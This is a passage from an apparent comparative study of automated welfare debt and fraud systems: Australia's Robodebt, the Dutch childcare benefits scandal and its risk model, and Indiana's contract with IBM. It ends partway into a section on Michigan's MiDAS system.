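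In the worked example of early adoption, an agency skips testing because the result would come too late. The Robodebt pilot ended more than a year before the online system went fully live in September 2016, so its results came in time. A tight deadline can explain a thin proposal in March 2015, but not why the department set aside results it already had. Once the savings were in the budget, acting on a bad result would have meant telling ministers that some of that money might not exist.

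In September 2016 Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, despite knowing of unresolved faults. The system sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count the same job twice if the employer's name did not match exactly. Staff had put off testing the screens with users until 2017. Savings were the programme's key performance indicator, according to Parliament of Australia's *Debt recovery*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry. The royal commission concluded that stopping was never an option because of the focus on savings.

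Frontline staff also raised concerns. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and then her director that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. The royal commission found that Campbell did not engage with the substance of what she wrote. By then newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts.

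The minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, responded by repairing parts of the system but kept income averaging. Among other changes, a staff member now had to take a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. The royal commission accepted that he believed Cabinet's decision obliged him to carry out the scheme, but thought he could still have investigated and taken the problem to a more senior minister. His belief is probably the clearest sign that an approved budget measure was harder to stop than a proposal.

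More warnings followed over the next two and a half years.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A tribunal found that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt | Human Services neither appealed nor changed its method |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC, which the department had hired, drafted a critical report | Human Services never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
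| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no statutory basis for a debt under challenge in court | Human Services decided to consult the Solicitor-General, but took five months to send the brief |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, found that averaged data alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

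The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, could have ended the scheme much sooner. It began an investigation in early 2017 and asked about the legal basis for averaging. Social Services sent a new internal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and held back the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman asked specifically for earlier advice, officials handed it over but wrongly said that Human Services had since changed its proposal to meet the concerns. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticised how the system worked but accepted that its rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report for two years as proof that Robodebt was legal.

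Two women finally forced the government to address the scheme's legality by challenging their debts in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt of the first, Madeleine Masterton, to nil, hoping that her case would end without a ruling. The settlement with the second, Deanna Amato, included a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged data, and it closed the scheme in June 2020.

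### How the cost reached claimants

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw a discrepancy checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply payment details. Robodebt saved money by giving most of this work to the recipient. Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. The department asked about periods up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some people could no longer get records because their employer had gone out of business. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

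Some of the cost came back to Human Services, because people who couldn't use the website phoned instead. The department had to take on large numbers of short-term and agency workers to handle the calls.

Human Services recovered debts from people still on benefits by cutting their payments, which it could do without going to court. A community legal centre told the Senate committee that the standard deduction was 15%. If former recipients did not respond, Human Services could send their debts to a private collector. It told the committee in March 2017 that about 10% of debts went to collectors, and in May that about 20% did. It then reported that 42% of the debts raised under the new scheme between July 2016 and February 2017 had gone to collectors. After the department sent 6,600 letters to the wrong addresses, about 5,000 people first learned of their supposed debt from a collector.

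The collectors worked on commission. Probe Group, one of the firms, told the Senate inquiry that it received a percentage of the money people paid back, according to The New Daily's *Private debt collector paid by commission for Centrelink 'robo-debt' program* (2017). The tax office, by contrast, paid its collectors a flat fee for each case. Commission on money received is less harmful than commission on promises to pay, which a consumer law centre told the committee would encourage collectors to agree to instalments that people can't afford. Still, a collector on commission earns the same from a dollar that someone never owed as from a genuine debt. If the person disputed the debt, the case went back to the department and the collector had nothing to pursue in the meantime.

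Human Services kept the commission rate secret on commercial grounds, but it appears from the totals to have been about 12%. The New Daily (2023) reported from the royal commission's figures that three firms received A$11.6 million for Robodebt work. They recovered A$97 million, about a tenth of the A$955 million that the government had referred to them. In 2014–15, just before the scheme, the collector Dun & Bradstreet also earned about 12%, receiving about A$8.07 million for recovering A$67.57 million, according to figures that the department gave to the Parliament of Australia.

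The Australian National Audit Office traces the use of collectors on commission for benefit debts back to 1996, so the savings target did not create this incentive. Robodebt changed how many doubtful debts went to the collectors. In February 2017 the department recalled all the Robodebt debts it had sent out, but in May it raised the value of Dun & Bradstreet's contract for the year from A$10.9 million to A$13.9 million, according to AusTender's *Debt Recovery Service* (2016). That contract covered debt recovery in general, so the increase may have been unrelated to Robodebt.

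The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. Many other people described lasting distress after being falsely accused, and the savings estimate included none of these harms.

### Refunds and compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts that the royal commission put at A$1.751 billion. A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, gives slightly different figures of A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, of whom 381,000 were pursued for repayments of almost A$752 million. The refunds are probably included in the A$1.751 billion.

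Robodebt cost the government more than it brought in. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, a total that reflected its extension of the scheme to more years after the first budget. It received A$406 million, less than a tenth of that, and spent A$971 million on running the scheme and winding it down, leaving a net cost of A$565 million.

That figure predates the largest compensation payment. A class action began on the day averaging ended, and its first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to a new one. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments,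 so the new settlement could almost double the scheme's net cost. Some people will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment.

In terms of the adoption inequality, the government has ended up paying for a substantial share of the harm. But it is paying more than ten years after the decision, out of general funds, and mostly after the ministers and officials involved had moved on. Such a distant liability could hardly have made anyone more careful in March 2015.

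### Two findings of corruption out of six

The royal commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The investigators concluded that one of them, Withnell, knew averaging would be central to the scheme but told two Social Services officials that it would not be part of it. The other, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving out the 2014 advice and giving explanations she knew were misleading. The investigators did not recommend prosecution because prosecutors cannot legally use what the two admitted during the investigation, and the remaining evidence would not have proved an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

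The other four, who included Campbell and Morrison, did not engage in corrupt conduct. The later findings are hard to reconcile with the royal commission's on two points. The royal commission found that Withnell deliberately misled Cabinet. The later investigators thought colleagues might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the plan needed no new law, so they were not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee. The royal commission also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask the obvious question of why legislation was no longer needed. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the later inquiry cleared him because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*,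 says that this clears him of misleading Cabinet.

The inquiries disagree partly because they asked different questions. A minister can fail to make proper inquiries without acting corruptly. But the disagreement matters for explaining what caused Robodebt, because if officials deceived Cabinet, then Cabinet did not knowingly choose an unlawful scheme to save money.

### Savings pressure and its rivals

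Robodebt is an imperfect example of a cost shift because both departments belonged to the national government, so no higher level of government passed a bill to a lower one. Human Services also faced no penalty like a British council's loss of subsidy. If the savings failed to appear, the loss fell on the national budget, and officials risked only a minister's disappointment. Costs moved downwards only in the last step, from the department to claimants. The system also used fixed rules, which made its fault unusually easy to see. Anyone who knew that people's hours vary could work out that averaging would produce wrong debts. Officials under similar pressure would probably overlook a fault in a risk score more easily.

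There is good evidence that the search for savings mattered. The royal commission called projected savings a fundamental driver of the measure's place in the budget, and it blamed the pressure to meet the government's budget expectations for the departments' failure to advise Morrison frankly. But staff proposed mass averaging in June 2014, almost a year before any savings were in the budget, so booked savings can't explain where the idea came from. They better explain why the department went ahead after a poor pilot and kept going after the complaints began.

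Political aims are harder to separate from savings. The same package included a task force with seconded federal police to crack down on welfare fraud, and ministers often mentioned Robodebt and the task force together, although such fraud was minuscule according to evidence before the royal commission. The government kept the scheme going after it was clear that the savings would fall far short, and in June 2018 another minister approved travel bans for people with Robodebt debts, remarking that "We can go harder with this measure." This may suggest that money was not the only motive, though cancelling the scheme would have meant finding the missing savings elsewhere. The two motives also supported each other. The head of Social Services told the royal commission that choosing between savings measures involved asking whether the money was worth the political pain, and people on benefits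 could cause less of that than most.

Concealment explains how the scheme survived more than why it began. Human Services removed mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal when the savings depended on it, so at that stage concealment looks like a result of the pressure to find savings. By 2017 some officials also had a personal reason to hide the problem. The royal commission inferred that senior Human Services officials avoided independent legal advice partly because of what it would mean for their careers. Concealment could then have kept the scheme going even if the savings no longer mattered to anyone. *Monash Lens* adds, as a longer-term cause, that senior Australian officials now work on fixed-term contracts and fear losing their jobs if they displease a minister.

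The other possible explanations account for less. Human Services staff came up with the idea themselves, so nobody sold it to the department. Better technology let the department keep more of the tax office's data, and a shortage of compliance officers meant it could review only a small fraction of the discrepancies by hand. Those two factors help to explain why it had 866,857 old cases to look at, but not why it treated them as debts.

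Neither inquiry compares Robodebt with similar proposals that went well. Robodebt's package was one of 51 that the social services portfolio put forward in the same budget round, and the royal commission accepted that tight deadlines were normal. If most of the others turned out reasonably, a demand for quick savings is not enough to produce a scheme like this one. Robodebt may have differed because its savings depended on the step the lawyers objected to, so officials could not correct the proposal without losing the savings.

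## The Dutch inquiries into the childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax administration agreed to compensate other ministries if extra checks on benefits did not save enough to cover their cost. The department that ran Robodebt had no such obligation. Also in 2013, the tax administration began using a self-learning risk model to pick out suspicious applications. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the administration drove thousands of families into debt over small or imaginary errors, brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The agreement and the model both played a part, but most of the damage seems to have come from an older rule and from decisions that staff made by hand.

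Two committees of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, investigated the scandal. The first questioned ministers and senior officials under oath to find out what ministers had known. Parliament left risk profiles and blacklists out of the committee's remit. Its report was *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020). The second committee looked at 30 years of policy against benefit fraud and asked why it had gone so wrong. Its report was *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"; Tweede Kamer, 2024).

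### How a €100 shortfall became a €10,000 debt

Since 2005 the Dutch government has helped parents pay for childcare with a benefit based on family income and childcare costs. About 583,000 households receive it, according to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the rules and provides the budget. A department of the tax administration pays the money in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends. Until 2011 the department's computers could not check applications before payment, so it checked them afterwards, sometimes five years later, when the parents had long since spent the money on childcare.

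Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. Take an example close to one that Marseille, a law professor, gave the 2020 committee. A mother receives €10,000 in benefit for a year and owes the childminder €1,000 as her own share, but can prove that she paid only €900. The department could have dealt with the missing €100 in three ways:

- It could have made her pay the €100. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance from 2010 to 2014, at first wanted to do this for parents caught up in an early case.
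- It could have cut her benefit by a tenth, because she could not account for a tenth of her share. She would then have repaid €1,000.
- It could have decided that she had no right to the benefit at all, so that she had to repay €10,000.

The department chose the third, and did the same for other defects, such as a missing signature. The same gap in each of five years would have produced a debt of €50,000. The poorest parents generally had the largest debts because they received the most benefit. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes a mother who opened a letter telling her to repay €125,000.

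No statute explicitly required full repayment. When the department consulted the state's lawyer in 2009, he advised reducing the benefit and assessing each family individually, though he thought the stricter reading was arguable. The department believed it was dealing with fraudsters, so it chose the stricter reading and looked to the courts to confirm it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, did so repeatedly, and ruled that the department did not have to consider whether full repayment was proportionate. Marseille was convinced the judges would also have accepted the 10% version. Zijlstra, a professor who wrote a paper for the committee, thought this unlikely because the judges believed the law left them no choice. The court reversed its position in October 2019, and the government abolished the rule that December.

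A hardship clause might have limited the damage. The Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended one in 2004. The government refused because the department would have so many payments to handle that it would need to process them mechanically, and exceptions would disrupt the work.

How a parent had to repay depended on whether the department thought she was to blame. Normally she could ask to repay what she could afford, and after two years the department stopped actively collecting the rest. If it labelled the debt a result of intent or gross negligence, she had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or about €417 a month on a €10,000 debt. If she fell behind, it could seize her car or force the sale of her home. The department applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a sample that the government later checked, 94% of the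 labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020, often because nobody had properly recorded a reason.

### Extra staff who had to pay for themselves

The financial pressure began with budget cuts. In a hearing before the Tweede Kamer (2023), an MP put the savings that two governments had demanded from the tax administration at about €312 million, or €395 million by 2015 including pay and price adjustments the government had withheld. Weekers replied that the effect had been considerable. He said that he and the administration had sought part of the savings through greater efficiency and part by simplifying rules that took many staff to supervise.

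In the spring of 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. The department also tightened its checks on childcare benefit, although the fraud had not involved it. Weekers visited the department's staff and told them he had had enough. He promised parliament more checks before payment and warned that honest people might have to wait longer for their money.

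The checks would cost the tax administration money, while the savings would appear in the budgets of the ministries responsible for the benefits, so the Ministry of Finance asked those ministries to pay. Leijten and Van Huffelen's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President* (2020), an MP's questions with the state secretary's answers, sets out the terms. The tax administration would receive €25 million a year and the Ministry of the Interior €8 million, some of it for municipalities. If benefit spending fell by less than the combined €33 million a year, the tax administration would compensate the ministries for the difference.

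So the extra staff had to earn back their cost, mainly by stopping payments rather than by collecting debts. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits department, told the 2020 committee that the ministries wanted to recoup their money through applications the department did not pay. He hired about 100 people from April 2014. The committee puts the amount they had to earn back at €25 million a year, excluding the Ministry of the Interior's share.

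The *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* of the Belastingdienst (the Dutch tax administration), dated 22 August 2013, contains the officials' calculations. They expected to withhold advance payments on 251,000 applications a year, and to reduce spending by €245.6 million in 2014 and by €122.8 million a year from 2016. About 120,000 of the applications would come from the risk model and its profiles. The officials assumed that only 40% of these applicants would turn out to have no right to the money, which meant delaying payments to about 72,000 entitled people a year. They included the costs of salaries, software and counter staff, but no cost for this delay.

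The forecast also relied on a guess about how much debt would go uncollected. The officials assumed that, without the new checks, the department would discover the false claims later and recover half of the money, so they counted only the other half as a lasting saving. At the time, the department was failing to collect only about 10% of everything it reclaimed, but the officials expected a higher rate for the suspicious cases because these would include more fraud. At 10%, the lasting saving would have been about €25 million a year, less than the €33 million that the tax administration had guaranteed.

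Managers used the guaranteed amount as a target until 2019. In December 2018, on her second working day, Blankestijn's successor had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks, because the staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on extra checks to meet the business case. A government advisory committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner called the arrangement a form of moral corruption, and Van Huffelen agreed. Weekers told the 2020 committee that he had known about the business case, but not that managers were using it as a target.

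### The risk model, step by step

The department ran its risk classification model, a form of risk scoring, from April 2013. It worked as follows:

1. The department gave the model examples of correct and incorrect applications. From these it learned which of several dozen indicators tended to go with errors.
2. Each month the department ran it on new applications and changes, at first for rent benefit and childcare benefit.
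3. If an application scored high, the system took it out of normal processing and the department paid no advance. A member of staff then checked it by hand and could ask for documents. Applicants could also bring proof to a counter. They might wait three months, which the department could extend by another three. The officials summed up the policy in English as "No show, no money".
4. Every month the department used the results of earlier checks to adjust the model and its own procedures.

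According to the Belastingdienst, the share of selected applications that staff found to be wrong rose from 30% in April 2013 to more than 85% in June. But the department was judging its own decisions, and three months was probably too short for many objections to be resolved. The business case also doesn't explain how the department counted people who never came to the counter. If it counted them as wrong, the 85% partly measured how many people gave up. The officials expected the rate to fall to between 30% and 50% once they checked more people.

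Because the model learned from its own results, it could also have reinforced mistakes. If staff wrongly rejected a parent, the model may have learned to select similar parents the next month. In February 2014 senior managers decided to add files from the department's investigations of suspected fraud organisers to the material used to select risky cases. Many of the parents in those files had done nothing wrong.

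One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the model had used this indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and that doing so was discriminatory. The department had also kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities, which were irrelevant to their claims and should have been deleted in January 2014, according to Computable. In 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, equal to one month of the extra checks at €33 million a year. In 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Removing citizenship from a model may not prevent discrimination, because a neutral-looking feature such as a postcode can stand in for nationality or ethnicity, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

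The department stopped using the model in November 2019, when it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Its managers formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law, according to Tweede Kamer records. They had not adequately described its privacy risks or how to reduce them, and did not approve an assessment of those risks until March 2021.

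### What the model did and what people did

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to racial profiling in the model's design. The evidence of discrimination is strong, but the report overstates the model's role in causing the accusations. The policy of demanding full repayment dates from 2009, four years before the model, and many parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement.

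The best-known case, CAF 11, shows how the manual route worked. The tax administration set up the CAF team in August 2013 to find people who organised benefit fraud. The team could not stop payments itself, but the benefits department often responded to its investigations by stopping payments to every client of a suspect childcare agency. CAF 11 began with two reports from a local health authority in 2011 about an agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014 the department decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. Investigators visited the agency to check its books only in late May, and then concluded with the prosecutors that it had committed no fraud. The parents still had to prove their claims, and some had to repay several years' benefit because of one missing document.

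Officials knew that this method would hurt honest parents. In an evaluation in February 2014, a senior manager described the clients of a typical agency as 80% wrong and 20% right, an assumption with no data behind it, and the head of the tax administration accepted the approach. The same month, managers allowed staff to stop benefits on reasonable doubt instead of serious doubt. CAF investigations of childcare agencies almost never led to a prosecution, but in a 2019 debate in the Tweede Kamer, an MP noted that some of the 169 other CAF cases would have involved real fraud.

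The various sources of harm overlapped, but they differed in scale and in how much they depended on software.

| Source of harm | When | Known scale | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment for a partial shortfall | 2009 to 2019 | Turned small gaps into debts of a year's benefit or more | None needed |
| Court rulings upholding it | Until October 2019 | Left parents almost no remedy | None |
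| Stopping payments to whole groups | Until mid-2016 | About 302 parents in CAF 11 alone | Little, since staff chose the groups |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | Counted for 2012 to 2019 | 25,000 to 35,000 people | Unclear |
| Risk model | April 2013 to November 2019 | About 120,000 selections a year planned, most of them for rent benefit | Chose whom staff would check |

The role of software in assigning the intent label is unclear. A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label automatically, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for affordable repayment. In late 2020 the committee still did not know whether the department had done this. Such a rule would have been much cruder than the risk model, and might have done more harm.

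Comparing rent benefit with childcare benefit gives a rough idea of how much harm the model did by itself. During the pilot the model selected five rent applications for every three childcare applications, and the same savings target covered both. Yet the scandal centred on childcare benefit, which had more complicated rules and larger sums, and where a small shortfall could cancel a whole year's payments. The department later found that biased treatment had affected other benefits too, so people who claimed rent benefit were not entirely spared. But the comparison suggests that a high score did the most damage when claimants then had to repay everything.

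The model still matters to the people it selected, because a scoring system that picks out non-citizens more often exposes more of them to the rules that follow, however harsh those are. The 2024 committee concluded that flaws in this kind of supervision had brought certain groups to officials' attention more often and had violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

### Warnings and the repair operation

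Several people inside the government noticed the harm early. In August 2013 officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs told their minister that full repayment felt like a very heavy punishment for parents who had not known the rules. In late 2014 tax officials proposed asking such parents only for their unpaid share, but the ministry did not want to change the policy, and nobody drafted an amendment for ministers to decide on. In March 2017 a legal adviser in the benefits department, Sandra Palmen, recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents. Her managers did not follow her advice, and parliament saw the full memo only in 2020.

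The national ombudsman also recommended compensation in August 2017. A month later the government told parliament that it had found no sign of unnecessary harm. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary at the time, later called this answer idiotic. Questions from journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws led the department to re-examine its evidence. In June 2019 Wiebes's successor accepted that the department had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters. By Christmas the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents then in that group.

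Repairing the rest has been much slower. In December 2020 the government promised every affected parent at least €30,000, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of the repair operation, hopes to finish it by the end of 2027, and its budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is about 12 times the total savings forecast in the business case for 2014 to 2019. But the budget covers harm from all the sources in the table, including harm done before the business case existed.

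The government had completed nearly all of its full assessments of parents' cases before 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work concerns parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation. They can claim through a government website or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out an amount. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that four out of five chose the foundation, although the website was about three times as fast. The foundation was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete 675. At 300 a month, it would finish roughly 4,500 cases by the end of 2027 instead of 10,000. Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, cited a wait of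 180 days before the foundation started on a claim.

In December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a court ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If other children can rely on that ruling, many more people could have claims, and the cost could rise further.

### How much the target explains

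The target of earning back €33 million cannot explain why the department started using the model, because the pilot began in April 2013, four months before officials finished the business case. The main conditions were already in place by then. A new computer system had made checks before payment possible, two coalition agreements had promised a harder line on benefit fraud, and the tax administration was looking for efficiencies because of budget cuts. So financial pressure may have contributed to the decision, but through these cuts rather than the target.

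The target explains how widely the department used the model better than it explains the model's design. Selecting applications achieves little without staff to check them. The business case funded those staff and replaced a manual selection process that could not handle large numbers. The department stopped using the model as soon as it needed the staff elsewhere. The target also made appeals worse, as the postponed objections of 2018 show. But the evidence that it shaped the design is weak, since the inquiries do not connect the citizenship indicator with the need to save €33 million.

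The tax administration seems to have offered the guarantee in 2013 because it expected to meet it easily. Even on the officials' most cautious assumptions about the number and accuracy of selections, savings would have been about €63 million a year, nearly twice what they had promised. The pressure came later, when keeping the promise competed with other work. A penalty that an agency thinks it is unlikely to face may therefore do little to speed up adoption but still distort how the agency uses the system afterwards.

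An earlier savings measure makes a useful comparison. A law that took effect in January 2013 was supposed to save €25 million a year on childcare benefit through stricter checks and heavier penalties. Several witnesses told the 2020 committee that it had given the department no financial incentive. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister for social affairs, said he had had bigger problems than €25 million, and that spending on the benefit was falling anyway because many parents had lost their jobs. That saving was only a number in the budget, whereas the business case obliged the tax administration to make up any shortfall. The difference suggests that booked savings affect an agency most when it has to pay for missing them. (Dutch municipalities, which receive fixed budgets for welfare, have a similar reason to care about the result.)

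The model meets the definition of an immature system most clearly in its appeals, which were slow and not independent enough of the staff who had made the original decisions. Whether its error rate was known is less clear. The department had measured the model's accuracy, but crudely and without checking whether it treated citizens and non-citizens alike. The department then expanded the checks even though it expected most of the people selected to be entitled to their money. More testing might have found the discrimination, but officials had already accepted a high rate of false positives because the wait hurt applicants and not the tax administration.

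The fight against fraud is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the target. A committee of ministers, which the prime minister chaired from 2013, insisted on both a tough approach and business cases for new measures against fraud, so financial and political pressure worked in the same direction. The 2024 committee blamed both. It concluded that cuts had led agencies to adopt business cases, and that the prospect of savings then led them to look for extra fraud even where there was none. This describes the benefits department after 2013 well, but it does not explain why the department chose in 2009 to demand full repayment from parents, without a business case or a risk model.

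## Court and contract records: automation run by contractors in US states

The Australian and Dutch governments ran the systems behind their scandals themselves, but American states often hire companies to build or run theirs. The contract largely determines who pays if something goes wrong. Indiana's contract with IBM is unusually well documented because the two sides sued each other in 2010 and were still in court nine years later.

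### Indiana hires IBM

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to handle applications for food stamps (now SNAP), Medicaid and cash aid. People would apply online or through a call centre instead of meeting a caseworker in their county office. About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's subcontractors, but the state still made the final decision on each case.

Governor Mitch Daniels called the existing system "America's worst welfare system" and complained of errors, fraud and waste. According to the Indiana Court of Appeals in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014), a state that broke federal rules could lose federal money, and Indiana had the country's worst record of moving people from welfare into work. But fear of penalties for payment errors was probably not the main motive for outsourcing, since Indiana's food stamp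 error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan (Wu and Meyer, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, 2023). Daniels had already privatised toll roads and prison meals and also wanted lower administrative costs, so he might have outsourced welfare without any federal pressure.

Indiana modelled its design on one in Texas. Texas hired the consultancy Accenture in 2005 to computerise decisions about children's health insurance, and cancelled the contract in 2007 after a two-county launch wrongly ended thousands of cases. Indiana could have learned from this failure before launching its own system in October 2007, but it had already signed its contract.

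### What IBM would pay for

The contract listed sums that IBM would owe for particular failures:

- For missing a milestone in the rollout, $150,000 to $350,000.
- For missing a service target, such as deciding applications on time, $500 to $5,000.
- For federal penalties, half of whatever the state had to pay.

The half share of federal penalties and the accuracy standards applied only in the final phase, once all 92 counties were using the new system. Indiana never reached that phase, so IBM worked for almost three years without either.

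The largest service penalty was $5,000, about 0.04% of the roughly $12 million a month the state was paying IBM and its subcontractors. The smallest milestone penalty was 30 times as large. The contract set the same damages for late decisions as for failures in document scanning. IBM consistently met 19 of the 24 service targets, but those it missed included the targets for deciding on time.

At first, even the service targets for the new system applied only in the final phase. The state and IBM later agreed to start 11 of them in September 2008, but by then 59 counties had switched to the new system. When the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems in March 2009, IBM replied that 21 were unrelated to any measure in the contract and that six concerned standards not yet in force.

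These terms rewarded speed, but the state also chose to hurry. Problems appeared immediately in the 12-county pilot, and the head of the state's welfare agency complained of tens of thousands of unanswered calls. Five months later the state approved 27 more counties, and two months after that another 20. In October 2008 a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. As with Robodebt, officials had the pilot results in time to change the plan but did not change it.

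IBM had some bad luck. The recession more than doubled unemployment in Indiana, floods made most of the state a federal disaster area, and the state's new health insurance scheme drew more applicants than predicted. The old system would have struggled with these problems too.

### What happened to claimants

Caseworkers used to know each family and guide it through the forms. Under the new system, each call reached a different operator, and a single missing document could be enough for a refusal. Wu and Meyer, drawing on a book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, describe operators so far behind that they sometimes recommended refusing people just to look punctual. The multitask argument predicts this behavior, because the contract had targets for punctuality but its accuracy standards were not in force.

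Because the rollout stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could compare the counties that switched with those that did not. The recession affected both groups, so it is less likely to explain differences between them. A year after the switch, enrolment was 15% lower for food stamps, 24% lower for cash aid and 4% lower for Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the state abandoned the system.

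Lower enrolment does not prove wrongful denial, since some of the people who left may not have been entitled to benefits. Wu and Meyer's data weaken that explanation, because the people who dropped out at renewal were generally needier, with lower incomes, less education and more disability. But the people the system kept from enrolling were generally better off, so it may have screened new applicants as some economists would hope.

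Claimants had to sue the state to get better treatment. According to the ACLU of Indiana, the state's highest court ruled in 2012 that Indiana had violated the constitutional right to due process by rejecting claims without telling people which documents were missing.

### What the courts made IBM pay

The federal government held Indiana responsible, not IBM. In July 2009 the agency that oversees Medicaid found that the state was consistently breaking federal rules and ordered it to produce its own plan to fix this. Daniels cancelled the contract in October. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that days later a federal judge ordered the state to make faster decisions on food stamps, which it had to do without IBM.

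The trial judge ruled in 2012 that IBM had not seriously breached the contract. He blamed both sides and wrote that the state had tried "an untested theoretical experiment" on its welfare system, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana can’t collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules*. He also reasoned that IBM had met its obligations by paying the agreed sums whenever it missed a target.

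Four years later, in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the Indiana Supreme Court overturned his decision. It held that paying the agreed sums did not excuse IBM's repeated failure, because under the contract the state kept its right to cancel. Otherwise IBM could in effect have bought permission to decide applications late for a few thousand dollars a time. The court also rejected the recession and the floods as excuses, because the contract set out how IBM could request changes in such events and IBM had not requested any.

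Another judge then calculated the damages, and the Indiana Court of Appeals upheld them in 2018. After the cancellation, the state had spent more than $103 million extra on subcontractors and $22.5 million on other costs such as overtime, maintenance and offices. The contract capped direct damages at $125 million and indirect losses at $3 million, and the judge awarded both maximums. But the state owed IBM $49.5 million, mostly for taking over its subcontracts, so IBM had to pay a net sum of just over $78 million, less than a fifth of the $437 million it had received.

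The state also sought $36.5 million for staff it had hired, including 48 people it took on to rescue the project before the cancellation, but got nothing. It argued that the cap should be $158 million, because the contract allowed a higher limit if the previous year's fees were higher. But the court used the fees from the year before the lawsuit, which were lower than those from the year before the cancellation.

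The state's highest court upheld the $125 million in 2019, but one justice would have applied the $3 million cap instead (Indiana Courts, 2019). With the cap, Indiana would probably have owed IBM money overall.

All of these damages compensated the state for the cost of replacing the service, and none compensated families who went without food stamps or patients who lost Medicaid. In the adoption inequality, the share of the harm to claimants that IBM bore was close to zero, even though its liability to the state was large. The contract also made it expensive for the state to stop. If the state took over a major subcontract within seven years, it had to pay IBM $5 million or $10 million, and the courts enforced $40 million of these fees even though IBM had breached the contract.

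### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used its system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud from 2013 to 2015. The agency was under financial pressure. The recession had left Michigan owing the federal government more than $3 billion that it had borrowed to pay benefits, and the agency cut about a third of its staff around the time MiDAS launched.

Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) describes how the agency had the software built to decide as much of each claim as possible without staff. An accusation went through four steps:

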